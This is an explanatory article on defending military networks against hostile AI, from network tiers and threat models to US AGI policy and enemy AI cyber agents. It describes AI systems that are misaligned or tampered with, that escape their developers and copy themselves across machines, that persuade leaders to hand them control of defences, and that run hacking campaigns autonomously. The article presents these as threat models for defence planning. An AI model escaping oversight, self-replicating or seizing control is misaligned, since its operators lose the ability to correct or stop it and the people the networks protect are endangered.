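# Defending Military Networks Against Hostile AI, AGI and Superintelligence

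## Military networks, threat models and levels of AI

Military cybersecurity aims to keep an armed force's computers, radios and weapons out of an enemy's control. For most of its history, the enemy has been human spies, soldiers and criminals. Planners now also consider AI adversaries. These include malware that picks its own route through a network, the military's own AI models if somebody has tampered with them or they pursue aims nobody intended, and systems as capable as humans, or far more capable, that obey no government. Some of these exist and others are speculative. The public literature is mostly American or from NATO, and China and Russia disclose much less about how they defend their own systems.

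### The kinds of network

An armed force runs many networks and sorts the office ones by how secret their information is. In the United States, the lowest tier is an unclassified network for email, payroll and supplies, with guarded gateways to the internet. Much of what it holds is "controlled unclassified information", such as personnel files, which is not secret but which the government does not release. The higher tiers are SIPR, for secret material such as operational plans, and JWICS, for top-secret intelligence. Special access programs, which cover the most sensitive projects, admit only people on a list. NATO has its own tiers, up to one called Cosmic Top Secret, and every member state also keeps national networks.

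Encryption and separate hardware keep the tiers apart. Traffic from two tiers may share a long-distance cable, but encryption devices at each end make it unreadable to anyone on the other tier. Information that has to cross between tiers goes through a guard, also called a cross-domain solution, which is a machine that checks each message against rules on format and content, then passes or blocks it. The strictest kind is a data diode, hardware that can physically carry data in only one direction.

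An air-gapped network has no connection to any other network. This protection is imperfect because people carry things across the gap. In 2010 William Lynn, then US deputy defense secretary, disclosed that malware had spread through both unclassified and classified US systems after an infected flash drive was plugged into an American military laptop in the Middle East in 2008.

Tactical networks link vehicles, ships, aircraft and soldiers close to the fighting, mostly by radio. A well-known example is Link 16, which NATO forces use to share the positions of aircraft and ships. Bandwidth is limited, the enemy jams signals, and units lose their connection without warning. The enemy may also capture a radio with its encryption keys still loaded. A defender at headquarters can't count on seeing what happens on such a network or sending a fix in time.

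Weapons also contain computers. A fighter aircraft or missile may never connect to an office network, but ground crews load software and mission data into it and retrieve fault records, and an attacker could get in through their maintenance equipment. Inside many Western aircraft, components exchange data over MIL-STD-1553, a standard wiring system from the 1970s that doesn't verify the identity of connected devices.

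Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the command posts, and the links that carry orders to submarines, bombers and missile silos. It must work every time the president gives an order and must never trigger a launch without one, so a false warning is as much a failure as a broken link. Much of the American system is old and isolated (until 2019 part of it used eight-inch floppy disks), and its age keeps some attackers out. The replacement program will bring in modern software and the kinds of flaws that come with it.

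### Who defends them

In the United States, Cyber Command directs the defence of the Pentagon's networks, the Defense Information Systems Agency runs much of the shared infrastructure, and each military service looks after its own part. The National Security Agency sets security requirements for "national security systems", a legal category that includes classified networks and many military ones. Responsibility for securing a weapon lies mostly with the office that bought it and the company that built it. Strategic Command is responsible for the operation of NC3. An attacker who moves from a contractor's laptop to a weapon, or from an office network to a tactical one, therefore crosses several organisations' areas of responsibility.

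AI has already changed the instructions given to US military network defenders. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order gave the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, until July 2 to prioritise the cybersecurity of national security systems, and gave the Pentagon the same deadline to do so for its own systems. The Pentagon is also moving towards zero trust, a design in which every user, device and program must prove it is authorised each time it seeks access, even inside the network.

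NATO's arrangement is looser. The NATO Communications and Information Agency runs the alliance's common networks, and its Cyber Security Centre in Mons, Belgium, monitors them. Each ally defends its national networks to its own standard. Plans and intelligence pass between the common and national networks, so a weakly defended ally can expose what the others have shared with it.

### What a threat model contains

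A threat model is a statement of what a defender is protecting, who the adversary is, what abilities and access the adversary has, and what assumptions the defender is making. Security engineers write one before choosing defences, because a defence that stops one adversary may do nothing against another. The table shows a threat model for an ordinary case without AI, in which a foreign spy agency wants to steal a war plan.

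| Part | What it covers | The spy agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset | The thing worth protecting | A war plan on a secret network |
| Goal | What the adversary wants to do to it | Copy the plan unnoticed, so that the victim does not rewrite it |
| Capability | Skills, tools, money, staff | A few dozen good operators, some software flaws that nobody else knows about, years of patience |
| Access | Where the adversary stands at the start | No foothold on the secret network; can reach suppliers' systems over the internet |
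| Knowledge | What the adversary already knows | Names of staff officers, the brand of antivirus software, a rough map of the network |
| Path of attack | The steps from the starting point to the asset | Break into a supplier, get inside through its software, find a machine that touches both networks, copy files out slowly |
| Assumptions | What the defender takes for granted | The operators are people; the agency fears exposure; the encryption holds; no insider is helping |

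The path in the table is close to a real one. In October 2017 Rhee Cheol-hee, a member of South Korea's parliament, said that North Korean hackers had taken 235 gigabytes of data from the country's defence data centre the year before, including wartime plans drawn up with the United States. North Korea denied involvement. The intruders got in through antivirus software, and a server at the centre was connected to both the internet and the military's internal network. The two networks were supposed to be separate, so the error in the defenders' threat model was in its assumptions row.

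Each row also gives a defender something to work on. Splitting a network into compartments lengthens the attacker's path, and vetting suppliers reduces the attacker's access. The attacker's goal affects how long the defender has to notice the attack. A spy agency that wants to stay hidden has to move slowly, which gives the defender weeks or months to notice it. An attacker who means to switch off air defences an hour before a raid doesn't care about being noticed an hour later.

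Replacing the human operators with an AI can leave some rows of the threat model unchanged, including the asset and the supplier with poor security. The biggest changes are to capability, which comes to depend more on computing power than on trained staff, and to the assumptions. Defenders can no longer assume that the attacker works in shifts, and the threat of exposure or retaliation may not deter an AI that acts for nobody.

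A threat model can also err by making the adversary too strong. An adversary that can do anything beats every defence by definition, so a planner learns nothing from modelling it. Models of superhuman AI often have this problem. Planners can avoid it by stating which abilities the system has, where it starts, and what it still cannot do.

### Narrow AI, agents, AGI and ASI

Narrow AI is competent at one kind of task, such as spotting vehicles in satellite images or spreading through a network. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches capable humans across most cognitive work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds the best humans in almost every field.

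An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal, with little or no human direction. Whether a system is an agent does not depend on its level of AI. A narrow program that scans for weak passwords, logs in and repeats the process can be an agent, while a much more capable model that only answers questions in a chat window is not, although a person may well act on its answers. The difference matters to a network defender because an agent needs accounts, permissions and connections, which the defender can monitor or withdraw.

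Sources define the levels of AI differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform, with "competent" AGI starting at the median. A system could pass the DeepMind test, which leaves out physical tasks, well before it met OpenAI's definition.

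Definitions of ASI vary even more. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, says academics and industry usually use the term for hypothetical future systems that exceed human-level general intelligence. Guy Zidkia, who runs an AI company, gave a stricter definition to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, saying the term means surpassing "the best human minds across virtually every field". Giella also quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warning of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

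A well-run classified network might hold against a system somewhat better than a good human hacking team, but hardly anyone would promise that against Wang's version. The labels also hide how uneven a model's abilities can be, since it can outdo every human at one kind of work and be mediocre at another. So it is hard to assess a claim that some defence will or won't stop "AGI" without knowing what the system can do on a network, and for how long without help.

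### The "super intelligence" label

The US government uses a nearly identical term for something else. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that SI has the same definition that AI already had in statute: a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter meets that definition. Statutes, regulations and contracts already in force keep their wording unless somebody amends them.

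The definition may still change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, though only Congress can put it into statute.

The Pentagon followed on November 13 by renaming its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, who heads it, said its mission is to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The office's programs and partnerships continued as before. Vincent points out that neither the order nor the new name marks a technical milestone. Some experts told Terrill that the term is more aspirational than accurate (*What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, 2026).

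This can mislead readers of American defence documents. A Pentagon paper from late 2026 about "SI threats" may concern ordinary chatbots and image classifiers, while an academic paper with almost the same words in its title may concern a machine that no army could outwit. Usage also varies within the government. Giella found both terms on the same State Department page, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Federal law also still uses "artificial general intelligence", for instance in the statute that created the AI Futures Steering Committee, a Pentagon body meant to study advanced AI. The safest way to read any official text dated after September 2026 is to ignore the label and look for the abilities the text describes.

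### How much AI the networks already hold

Military networks already contain a lot of AI. The most widespread system is GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give its staff commercial AI models for office work. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and about half a million were using it almost daily, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office.

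The same week, the Pentagon's top AI officer gave a higher figure of more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). One week's users can't outnumber everyone who has ever logged in, so Mazol's count may be older. By either count, more than half the workforce has tried GenAI.mil.

The portal offers Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Oliverio (2026) reported in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* that the military version of ChatGPT arrived on August 31 and is available for controlled unclassified information. Mazol said the department would also extend such models to SIPR, JWICS and special access programs. By April 2026, staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil to help with their work.

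Palantir's Maven Smart System is used much closer to combat. It merges sensor data, intelligence and other feeds for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. Mazol said at an event that its user base had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The war with Iran drove much of the growth. Stanley said at the same event that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

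Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, cited in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In a threat model, this merges several assets into one, so defenders have fewer systems to watch, but an intruder who gets into Maven can see or alter far more than before. It is not publicly clear who runs Maven. In late November, Pentagon spokespersons declined to tell Vincent who was directing the program, after the renamed office had removed all but its top two positions from its website.

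## How planners classify hostile AI

The clearest official American instruction to plan against hostile AGI is Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026, the yearly defence policy law, which took effect in December 2025. Section 1535 ordered the Pentagon to set up the AI Futures Steering Committee. Military officers and scholars have described the adversary more fully than the law does, but they disagree about what it is. Some see hostile AI as a weapon that an enemy government uses against the United States. Others expect an AI with its own aims, which may already be running on American computers when it attacks.

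### Section 1535 and its committee

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, lists senior officials and officers as the committee's members. The deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's number two, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are co-chairs. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence, the comptroller and the chief AI officer. The heads of Cyber Command and Strategic Command are not on the list, though the secretary of defense may add them.

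Four of the committee's six duties concern AI that the Pentagon might adopt. The committee must write a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study the effects of using such systems in military networks, and propose guardrails, including ways for humans to override the AI. The other two duties concern adversaries. The committee must assess where their AI is heading, including any pursuit of AGI. It must also analyse the threat from their use of advanced AI and develop "counter-artificial intelligence strategies to defend against such use".

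The words "such use" limit the job to AI used by a state or group. A Pentagon system that misbehaves would fall under the duties on guardrails and override, but an AI that escaped from a company's laboratory and acted on no one's behalf doesn't clearly fall under any of the six duties.

Section 1535 also leaves AGI undefined, although it defines "innovation ecosystem". *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, a DefenseScoop news report, used a definition from IBM to explain the provision. The omission was deliberate, or at least the result of editing. Senator Mike Rounds had introduced a forerunner in July 2025, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". That bill called for "counter-artificial general intelligence strategies", which the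 final law broadened to "counter-artificial intelligence". The change lets the committee plan against the AI agents of 2026 without first arguing about whether they count as AGI, but it also makes it hard for Congress to tell whether the committee has done its job.

The law set a deadline of April 1, 2026 for creating the committee and requires it to meet at least every three months. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public sign by June 30 that the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either event, so this is weak evidence of a delay. But the committee has no staff or budget of its own, and if it meets only once every three months, it might meet just three or four times before its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027. The unclassified part of the report must be public. The committee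 expires at the end of 2027.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana proposed an agenda of six topics, all about China, and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. His office printed the letter in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks asked how advanced China's best AI is, how securely its developers work, what its officials think about AGI, and whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese data centre. He also asked whether AI that does AI research could give one country a lasting lead.

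Banks also asked how China might sabotage or poison the development of American AI, and what defences exist. This topic matters most to a network defender because the Pentagon buys its models from American companies, so a model poisoned during development could reach a military network through an ordinary purchase.

### Proposals for 2027

In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed a permanent "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI officer, which would go much further than a committee. The draft defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyber offence, persuasion and self-improvement. That is a higher bar than in Rounds's bill, which required only the potential to match human intelligence.

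Harrigan would also have the Pentagon sort AGI into tiers by capability, with attention to autonomy and "strategic deception". Staff would run wargames on AGI crises and write response plans that explain how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters in an emergency. A special unit would track Chinese AI, and a classified research programme would develop countermeasures. The draft would also require a study of whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself, in a secure central project.

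The draft's wargames would examine how AGI "could present acute national security risks or crises". That wording could cover a system that is no longer under anyone's control, whereas the threat duty in Section 1535 requires a human enemy.

Two other proposals address different aspects of the threat. Foushee (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, called for a review of catastrophic risks from the Pentagon's own purchase and use of advanced AI. Harrigan's idea was not entirely new, since Moolenaar (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, had already proposed an initiative to study advanced AI and the competition with China.

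Harrigan's amendment reached the House floor in July 2026 as number 153, in a bundle of amendments due for a single vote. The one-line summary in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* mentions tracking Chinese AI and preparing to counter "adversarial AI" but not AGI, so the floor version may have been narrower than the June draft. The House also adopted more modest measures by voice vote, including a report on AI-powered attacks and scams against military installations.

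The House passed its bill on July 22. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed 50–46 on July 14, according to MeriTalk, with Democrats objecting to military action involving Iran and to the size of the budget. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on December 8, but its announcement didn't list individual provisions. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not yet settled their differences. No AGI initiative for 2027 will be law until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

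### Other governments

Official statements from other countries are shorter and mostly less specific. NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 lists protection against adversaries' use of AI among its aims, which again means AI used by people. In its 2025 assessment of the threat up to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise treated AI as something that makes human hackers faster and more effective. But Britain's civilian National AI Strategy of 2021 had already committed the government to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence".

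China has published a comparable warning, also through a civilian body. In 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee issued an AI safety framework that lists, among future risks, AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. The People's Liberation Army says much less in public about such threats to its own networks, but it is buying the technology. Dan Tadross of Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, told senators in March 2025 that the PLA had issued 81 contracts to language-model companies in the first half of 2024 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*, 2025). If the figure is right, Chinese defenders probably face their own version of the tampering and misalignment problem.

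### Weapon or actor

If hostile AI is a weapon, some person or government decided to use it, and a defender can threaten or negotiate with that government. If the AI is an actor, nobody ordered the attack, so retaliating against a country would punish the wrong party and might start a war.

*Singularity Race* (Hopkins, 2022), a master's thesis at the US Army's staff college, presents an extreme version of the weapon view. Major Kyle Hopkins assumed that an adversary of the United States had built an ASI and asked how that adversary would use it. He gave the system 13 abilities, including "network dominance" and the ability to impersonate people in real time, manipulate behaviour, commandeer legitimate authorities and raise insurgent forces. A "controlling agent", which may be a state or a smaller group, directs the ASI. The agent's aims include preserving itself and its ASI, stopping rival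 ASIs and weakening the great powers.

Hopkins concluded that ASI poses an "extreme risk" to military operations in the medium term and possibly sooner. He used scenarios, including a fictional one called Operation Daedalus, and chose the machine's abilities at the outset, so his thesis is better evidence of how bad an ASI attack would be than of how likely it is. Although he was writing more about strategy than networks, he makes a useful point about deterrence, which is that a controlling agent that wants to survive has something to lose.

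Jim Mitre of RAND, a research institute that works extensively for the Pentagon, covered both views at the March 2025 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee. He described five problems that AGI could create. It might provide a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't hit back. It might shift the balance of power towards the countries that adopt it best. It might act as a "malicious mentor" that teaches amateurs to write dangerous malware. The race to build it might set off a conflict. Finally, an AGI might become an independent actor, break out of the system that holds it and operate across cyberspace beyond human control.

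Rounds chaired that hearing. His bill four months later directed the Pentagon to study "adversarial use" of AGI. Neither the bill nor the law that followed mentions the independent actor.

The oldest of the military essays, *A.I. & the Art of (Machine) War*, deals only with superintelligent AI. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Sullivan, a member of the Army War College's class of 2017, wrote it for the college's online journal, War Room. He argued that superintelligent AI is realistic and that private companies, whose interests differ from the government's, will probably build it without effective limits. In his view, such an AI would threaten human survival even if it had no malice. It might compete with people for resources while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal, as in Elon Musk's joke about a strawberry-picking robot that covers the world in strawberry fields. It might also interpret a single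 human action as a threat to its existence and defend itself.

Sullivan was right that private companies would lead, as the commercial models on GenAI.mil show. The argument that a superintelligence can't be controlled is much weaker. Sullivan calls the idea of control a "logical fallacy" because the runaway growth in intelligence that produces such a system is unintended by definition, and expects the system to get past any physical or digital barrier. Network defenders most need to find out whether any barrier would work, and Sullivan assumes that none would. This assumption also makes the adversary too strong for a threat model to be useful.

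A system can also start as a weapon and become an actor. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, argues that an AGI, unlike a nuclear bomb, might change its purpose and turn on its operators without their noticing. Zweibelson uses "AGI" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability, which is closer to what most writers call ASI. A government that released such a system might truthfully deny ordering the attack that followed, but the victim would have trouble believing the denial.

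Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, similarly distinguishes two races in the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*. One is the familiar race against China for economic and military supremacy. The other is towards AGI or superintelligence itself, which he calls "alien to our strategic thinking".

### Outside or inside

An adversary that starts outside a network needs a way in, such as a software flaw, a stolen password or an infected flash drive, and the defender can try to block those routes. An AI that starts inside already has an account, permissions and people who are used to working with it, so much of the security around the network does nothing to stop it.

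The Pentagon's own policy makes this question pressing. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, described adopting military AI as a "race" in its January 2026 AI strategy. Basumallik and colleagues quote Hegseth's statement in the same memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth may be right about the trade-off, but he accepts that some models on American military networks will not do quite what their operators intend.

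An AI may also get into a military network because people let it in. Zweibelson's 2026 article opens with a fictional war in 2030. An American AGI persuades US leaders that only it can stop a Chinese AGI, and they give it control of all national defence systems. Within 12 hours, the Chinese AGI responds, and the two systems destroy each other and most advanced technology. Zweibelson argues that nobody without an AGI could defend against one or deter it. In his story, however, the AI needs human permission to get onto the networks, and the leaders could have refused.

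Zweibelson had already worried about this kind of handover in *The Singleton Paradox* (2023), which borrowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" for a single authority that makes the highest-level decisions for a whole society. An AI singleton would control the armed forces, including nuclear strategy, without hacking anything. At the time, he thought such systems were "decades if not centuries away" and complained that the military was not seriously debating them. By 2026, he expected AI to surpass human ability within a decade.

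### Six classes of adversary

The two questions separate most of the adversaries that planners discuss. An enemy's agent and a tampered friendly model are both weapons, but the agent starts outside the network and the model starts inside it. A misaligned friendly model also starts inside, but no enemy directs it. A rogue AGI starts outside and acts for itself. ASI has its own row in the table because its abilities set it apart more than its origin or loyalty do. The second row covers what researchers call military AI cyber agents (MAICAs) and highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs).

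| Class | Who directs it | How it gets access | Can threats deter it? | Has anyone observed it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enemy's narrow agent | A state, or hackers working for one | Infected files, stolen passwords, known software flaws | The state behind it, if the victim can identify that state | Yes. In 2025 Ukraine reported malware that got its commands from a language model |
| Enemy's highly autonomous agent | A state sets the aim, and the AI chooses the steps | The same routes, plus new flaws that it finds itself | The state, but less reliably, since it may not control every step | In part. In 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese state campaign in which AI did most of the hacking and people made the key decisions |
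| Tampered friendly AI | An enemy, through poisoned data, an altered model or hidden instructions | The victim installs it | The enemy, if the victim discovers the tampering and traces it | In experiments; no publicly confirmed case on a military network |
| Misaligned friendly AI | Nobody; it departs from its operators' intentions | Its operators gave it access | No, but operators can restrict it, retrain it or switch it off | In tests and civilian use; no publicly confirmed case on a military network |
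| Rogue AGI | Nobody | It escapes from its developer or owner, then breaks in or deceives people into helping | Unknown; it would need to value something that a state could threaten | No |
| ASI | A state, a company or nobody | Any of these routes, or by persuading leaders to let it in | Perhaps its controller, if it has one | No |

There is less evidence for the lower rows of the table, and an adversary can move from one row to another. An enemy's autonomous agent becomes a rogue AI if its owners lose control of it, and so does a misaligned Pentagon model if it copies itself onto outside computers. A defender who sees strange activity on a network may not know for days which row applies. A misaligned model and a tampered one could look the same in the logs, but only tampering means that a foreign government has committed a hostile act.

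The table has no row for Mitre's malicious mentor because the AI only gives advice and a human carries out the attack. The old threat model still works for this case if it assumes a more capable human attacker.

### Is AGI planning a distraction?

Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness*, a digest that sets opposing views of a story side by side, summarises the complaint of the steering committee's critics as AGI being "a dangerous distraction" from America's real competitive edge. For network defenders, the worry is that senior officials will spend their time on hypothetical machines while ordinary AI goes unchecked.

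Much of the military's AI is going unchecked. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the office meant to oversee the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026. The 2026 NDAA orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but Basumallik and colleagues note that the method isn't due until June 2027 and the assessments not until January 2028. The requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and exempts those still in research and testing, so a powerful model used by a small team could escape assessment.

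Supporters of AGI planning reply that it takes little effort compared with the harm it could prevent. Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the government should plan for AGI because it is plausible and its consequences would be profound, even though experts disagree about when it will arrive. Mitre asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. If the government waited until that week to work out a response, the response would probably be bad. Basumallik and colleagues add that the Pentagon might otherwise neglect this kind of planning, because its leaders always have something more urgent to do.

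The steering committee has no budget, so it can hardly be taking money from present defences, but it may take attention from them. The chief AI officer sits on the committee and also leads the team that must assess the Pentagon's current models. Harrigan's initiative would make the same office responsible for wargames, an intelligence unit, a countermeasures programme and an education course for every general and admiral. The critics have a point if these jobs compete for the same few experts.

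How useful it is to plan for future AI depends on the kind of planning. A reliable way for humans to override an AI, which Section 1535 tells the committee to consider, would help with a faulty agent on GenAI.mil today and might help with an AGI later. The same is true of a tested procedure for reaching an AI company's engineers during a crisis. It is much harder to see what a network defender would do differently after studying Zweibelson's scenario of a war in 2030, in which two machines fight a battle that humans can neither follow nor affect.

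## Attacks on military networks by enemy AI agents

There is more evidence for the threat from AI agents working for enemy states than for any other AI adversary that planners consider. NATO researchers described such an agent before language models could write useful code, and by 2025 state hackers were using AI for most of the work of breaking into networks. No AI is yet publicly known to have broken into a well-defended military network and run a long operation there without human help.

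### Malware on a vehicle that nobody can reach

NATO set up a research group called IST-152 in 2016 to design the autonomous intelligent cyber-defense agent (AICA), software that would defend military systems without waiting for humans. The group published its design in 2018 and a revised version in 2019. The revised version, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron et al., 2019), describes the enemy the software would fight in order to work out what the software had to do. The paper assumes a war against a technically sophisticated state whose malware gets into NATO's tactical networks and attacks command systems and weapons.

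They then narrowed the problem to one vehicle, ship or drone with one or more computers on board. Malware has compromised at least one of these computers, or the defenders suspect it has. The enemy is jamming the radio, or the crew is keeping silent to avoid detection, so the vehicle can rarely contact headquarters. This rules out the usual way of defending a network, in which sensors send data to a central site where specialists look for intruders. A drone has no crew to do that work, and the crew of a vehicle or ship doesn't have the training or the time.

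The malware in this threat model can reason and adapt, and its methods evolve quickly. If it learns that defensive software is on the same computer, it tries to find and destroy that software. Kott and colleagues therefore wanted their defender to hide too. They accepted the risk that a defender acting alone might delete something important and disable a friendly computer, because letting the enemy's attack continue could get people killed. The threat model assumes the malware is already inside, which makes sense for designing a defence but does not establish how often an enemy would get that far.

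In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported similar but more primitive malware, which sent requests to a language model on the internet and ran the commands that came back. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that belongs to Russian military intelligence.

That program would have been useless on the jammed vehicle, because it couldn't have reached its model. The strongest language models also need far more computing power than a vehicle carries. Malware on a cut-off platform has to carry a much smaller model or follow rules written in advance. AI attackers are therefore weakest on the networks that human defenders find hardest to reach, although this protection will shrink as small models improve.

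### MAICAs and critical infrastructure

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025), of the Australian National University, worry more about the civilian internet than the battlefield. They define MAICAs as fully autonomous AI agents that plan and execute cyber operations. For example, a state might tell a MAICA to disrupt another country's election, and the agent would choose the targets, method and timing. Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that any state had deployed one.

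Dubber and Lazar argue that a state could build a military AI cyber agent (MAICA) mostly from existing parts. They use the "cyber kill chain", a model from the arms company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the attacker's aim. For each of the first six stages, they cite AI tools that can do the work alone or nearly alone. AI was weakest at the last stage, in which the attacker decides what to do with the access it has gained. A MAICA would also need a planning component to direct the other tools, and they call a reliable one a technical possibility rather than a fact.

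The remaining problem, which they describe as one of integration, is harder than that description suggests. If each of the seven stages works 80 percent of the time, the whole chain works only about 21 percent of the time (0.8^7). At 95 percent per stage, it works about 70 percent of the time. An attacker can improve these odds by trying again, and another attempt to get in may take almost no effort. But a mistake deep inside a closely watched network can alert the defenders and end the operation.

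A military AI cyber agent (MAICA) could cause a catastrophe partly because of what states would build it to do. Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim MAICAs at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening to cut these off is a powerful way to coerce a rival. A small state without nuclear weapons might want a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys or isolates its government. Competition would push states to field their agents before testing them properly.

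Then a state loses control of its agent, either during an attack or because the agent escapes during development. By the time anyone reacts, it has copied itself to machines in many countries, perhaps with pieces of its model spread among them, so shutting down one site no longer stops it. It keeps attacking the kinds of system it was built to attack, and removing it might require rebuilding parts of the world's telecommunications.

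The last step, from widespread infection to mass death, has the least support. Dubber and Lazar take their idea of catastrophe from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of the scale. No known cyberattack has killed anywhere near that many. The paper doesn't estimate how long power or water would have to stay off, or over how large an area, to do comparable harm.

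Dubber and Lazar also accuse two groups of researchers of overlooking the threat. They say AI safety researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom have shown that a superintelligence might escape human control but have been vague about how it would then cause damage. Governments can read such arguments and conclude that they can wait. Military ethicists, meanwhile, have concentrated on "killer robots". Unlike software, a robot that escapes control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so the result is closer to an industrial accident than a catastrophe.

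The paper's criticism of the ethicists is stronger than its criticism of the safety researchers, because the campaign to regulate autonomous weapons has mostly been about physical machines. The paper acknowledges that safety researchers had already named hacking as something a dangerous AI might do, so its complaint against them is about missing detail. Later work on HACCAs has supplied much of that detail.

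Dubber and Lazar answer three objections to their own argument:

- **MAICAs would be too brittle to work without people.** They reply that software has an easier time on a network than a robot has on a battlefield, because network traffic follows published formats. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 did more than $14 billion of damage between them without adapting at all. This is a fair point about spreading, but a published format won't tell an agent whether the server it has found is valuable or a decoy.
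- **Defenders would notice such large programs being copied.** They point to thieves who took hundreds of gigabytes from companies without anybody noticing in time. An agent could also install full copies only on suitable machines. They concede that a model spread over distant computers would run slowly. On military networks the objection is stronger than they allow, because a large model would have trouble getting through the guards between secrecy tiers.
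- **Governments could ban MAICAs.** They reply that inspectors couldn't verify a ban, since a state that reveals the software flaws it exploits makes them worthless. Code also leaks. A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency in 2016 and 2017, and criminals were soon using them.

A MAICA could harm an armed force without entering a military network by attacking the civilian companies that supply most bases with electricity, water and telephone service. Human hackers are already preparing for such attacks. In 2024 American agencies said Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had gained access to US energy, water, transport and communications networks so it could disrupt them in a crisis.

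### HACCAs and their five tactics

In March 2026 researchers proposed a more exact threshold, the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA). A HACCA can run an entire operation without supervision, on the scale of ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. This level of capability is the third of five on a RAND scale and roughly matches that of a leading ransomware gang. The fifth level covers the highest-priority operations of the United States, China and Russia, which may involve 1,000 people and $1 billion.

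An AI could therefore qualify as a HACCA and still be much weaker than the human units that classified networks already have to keep out. A single HACCA wouldn't change the threat model for such a network much. The bigger change is that a state could run a great many at once, and states without a thousand skilled hackers could buy or steal the ability.

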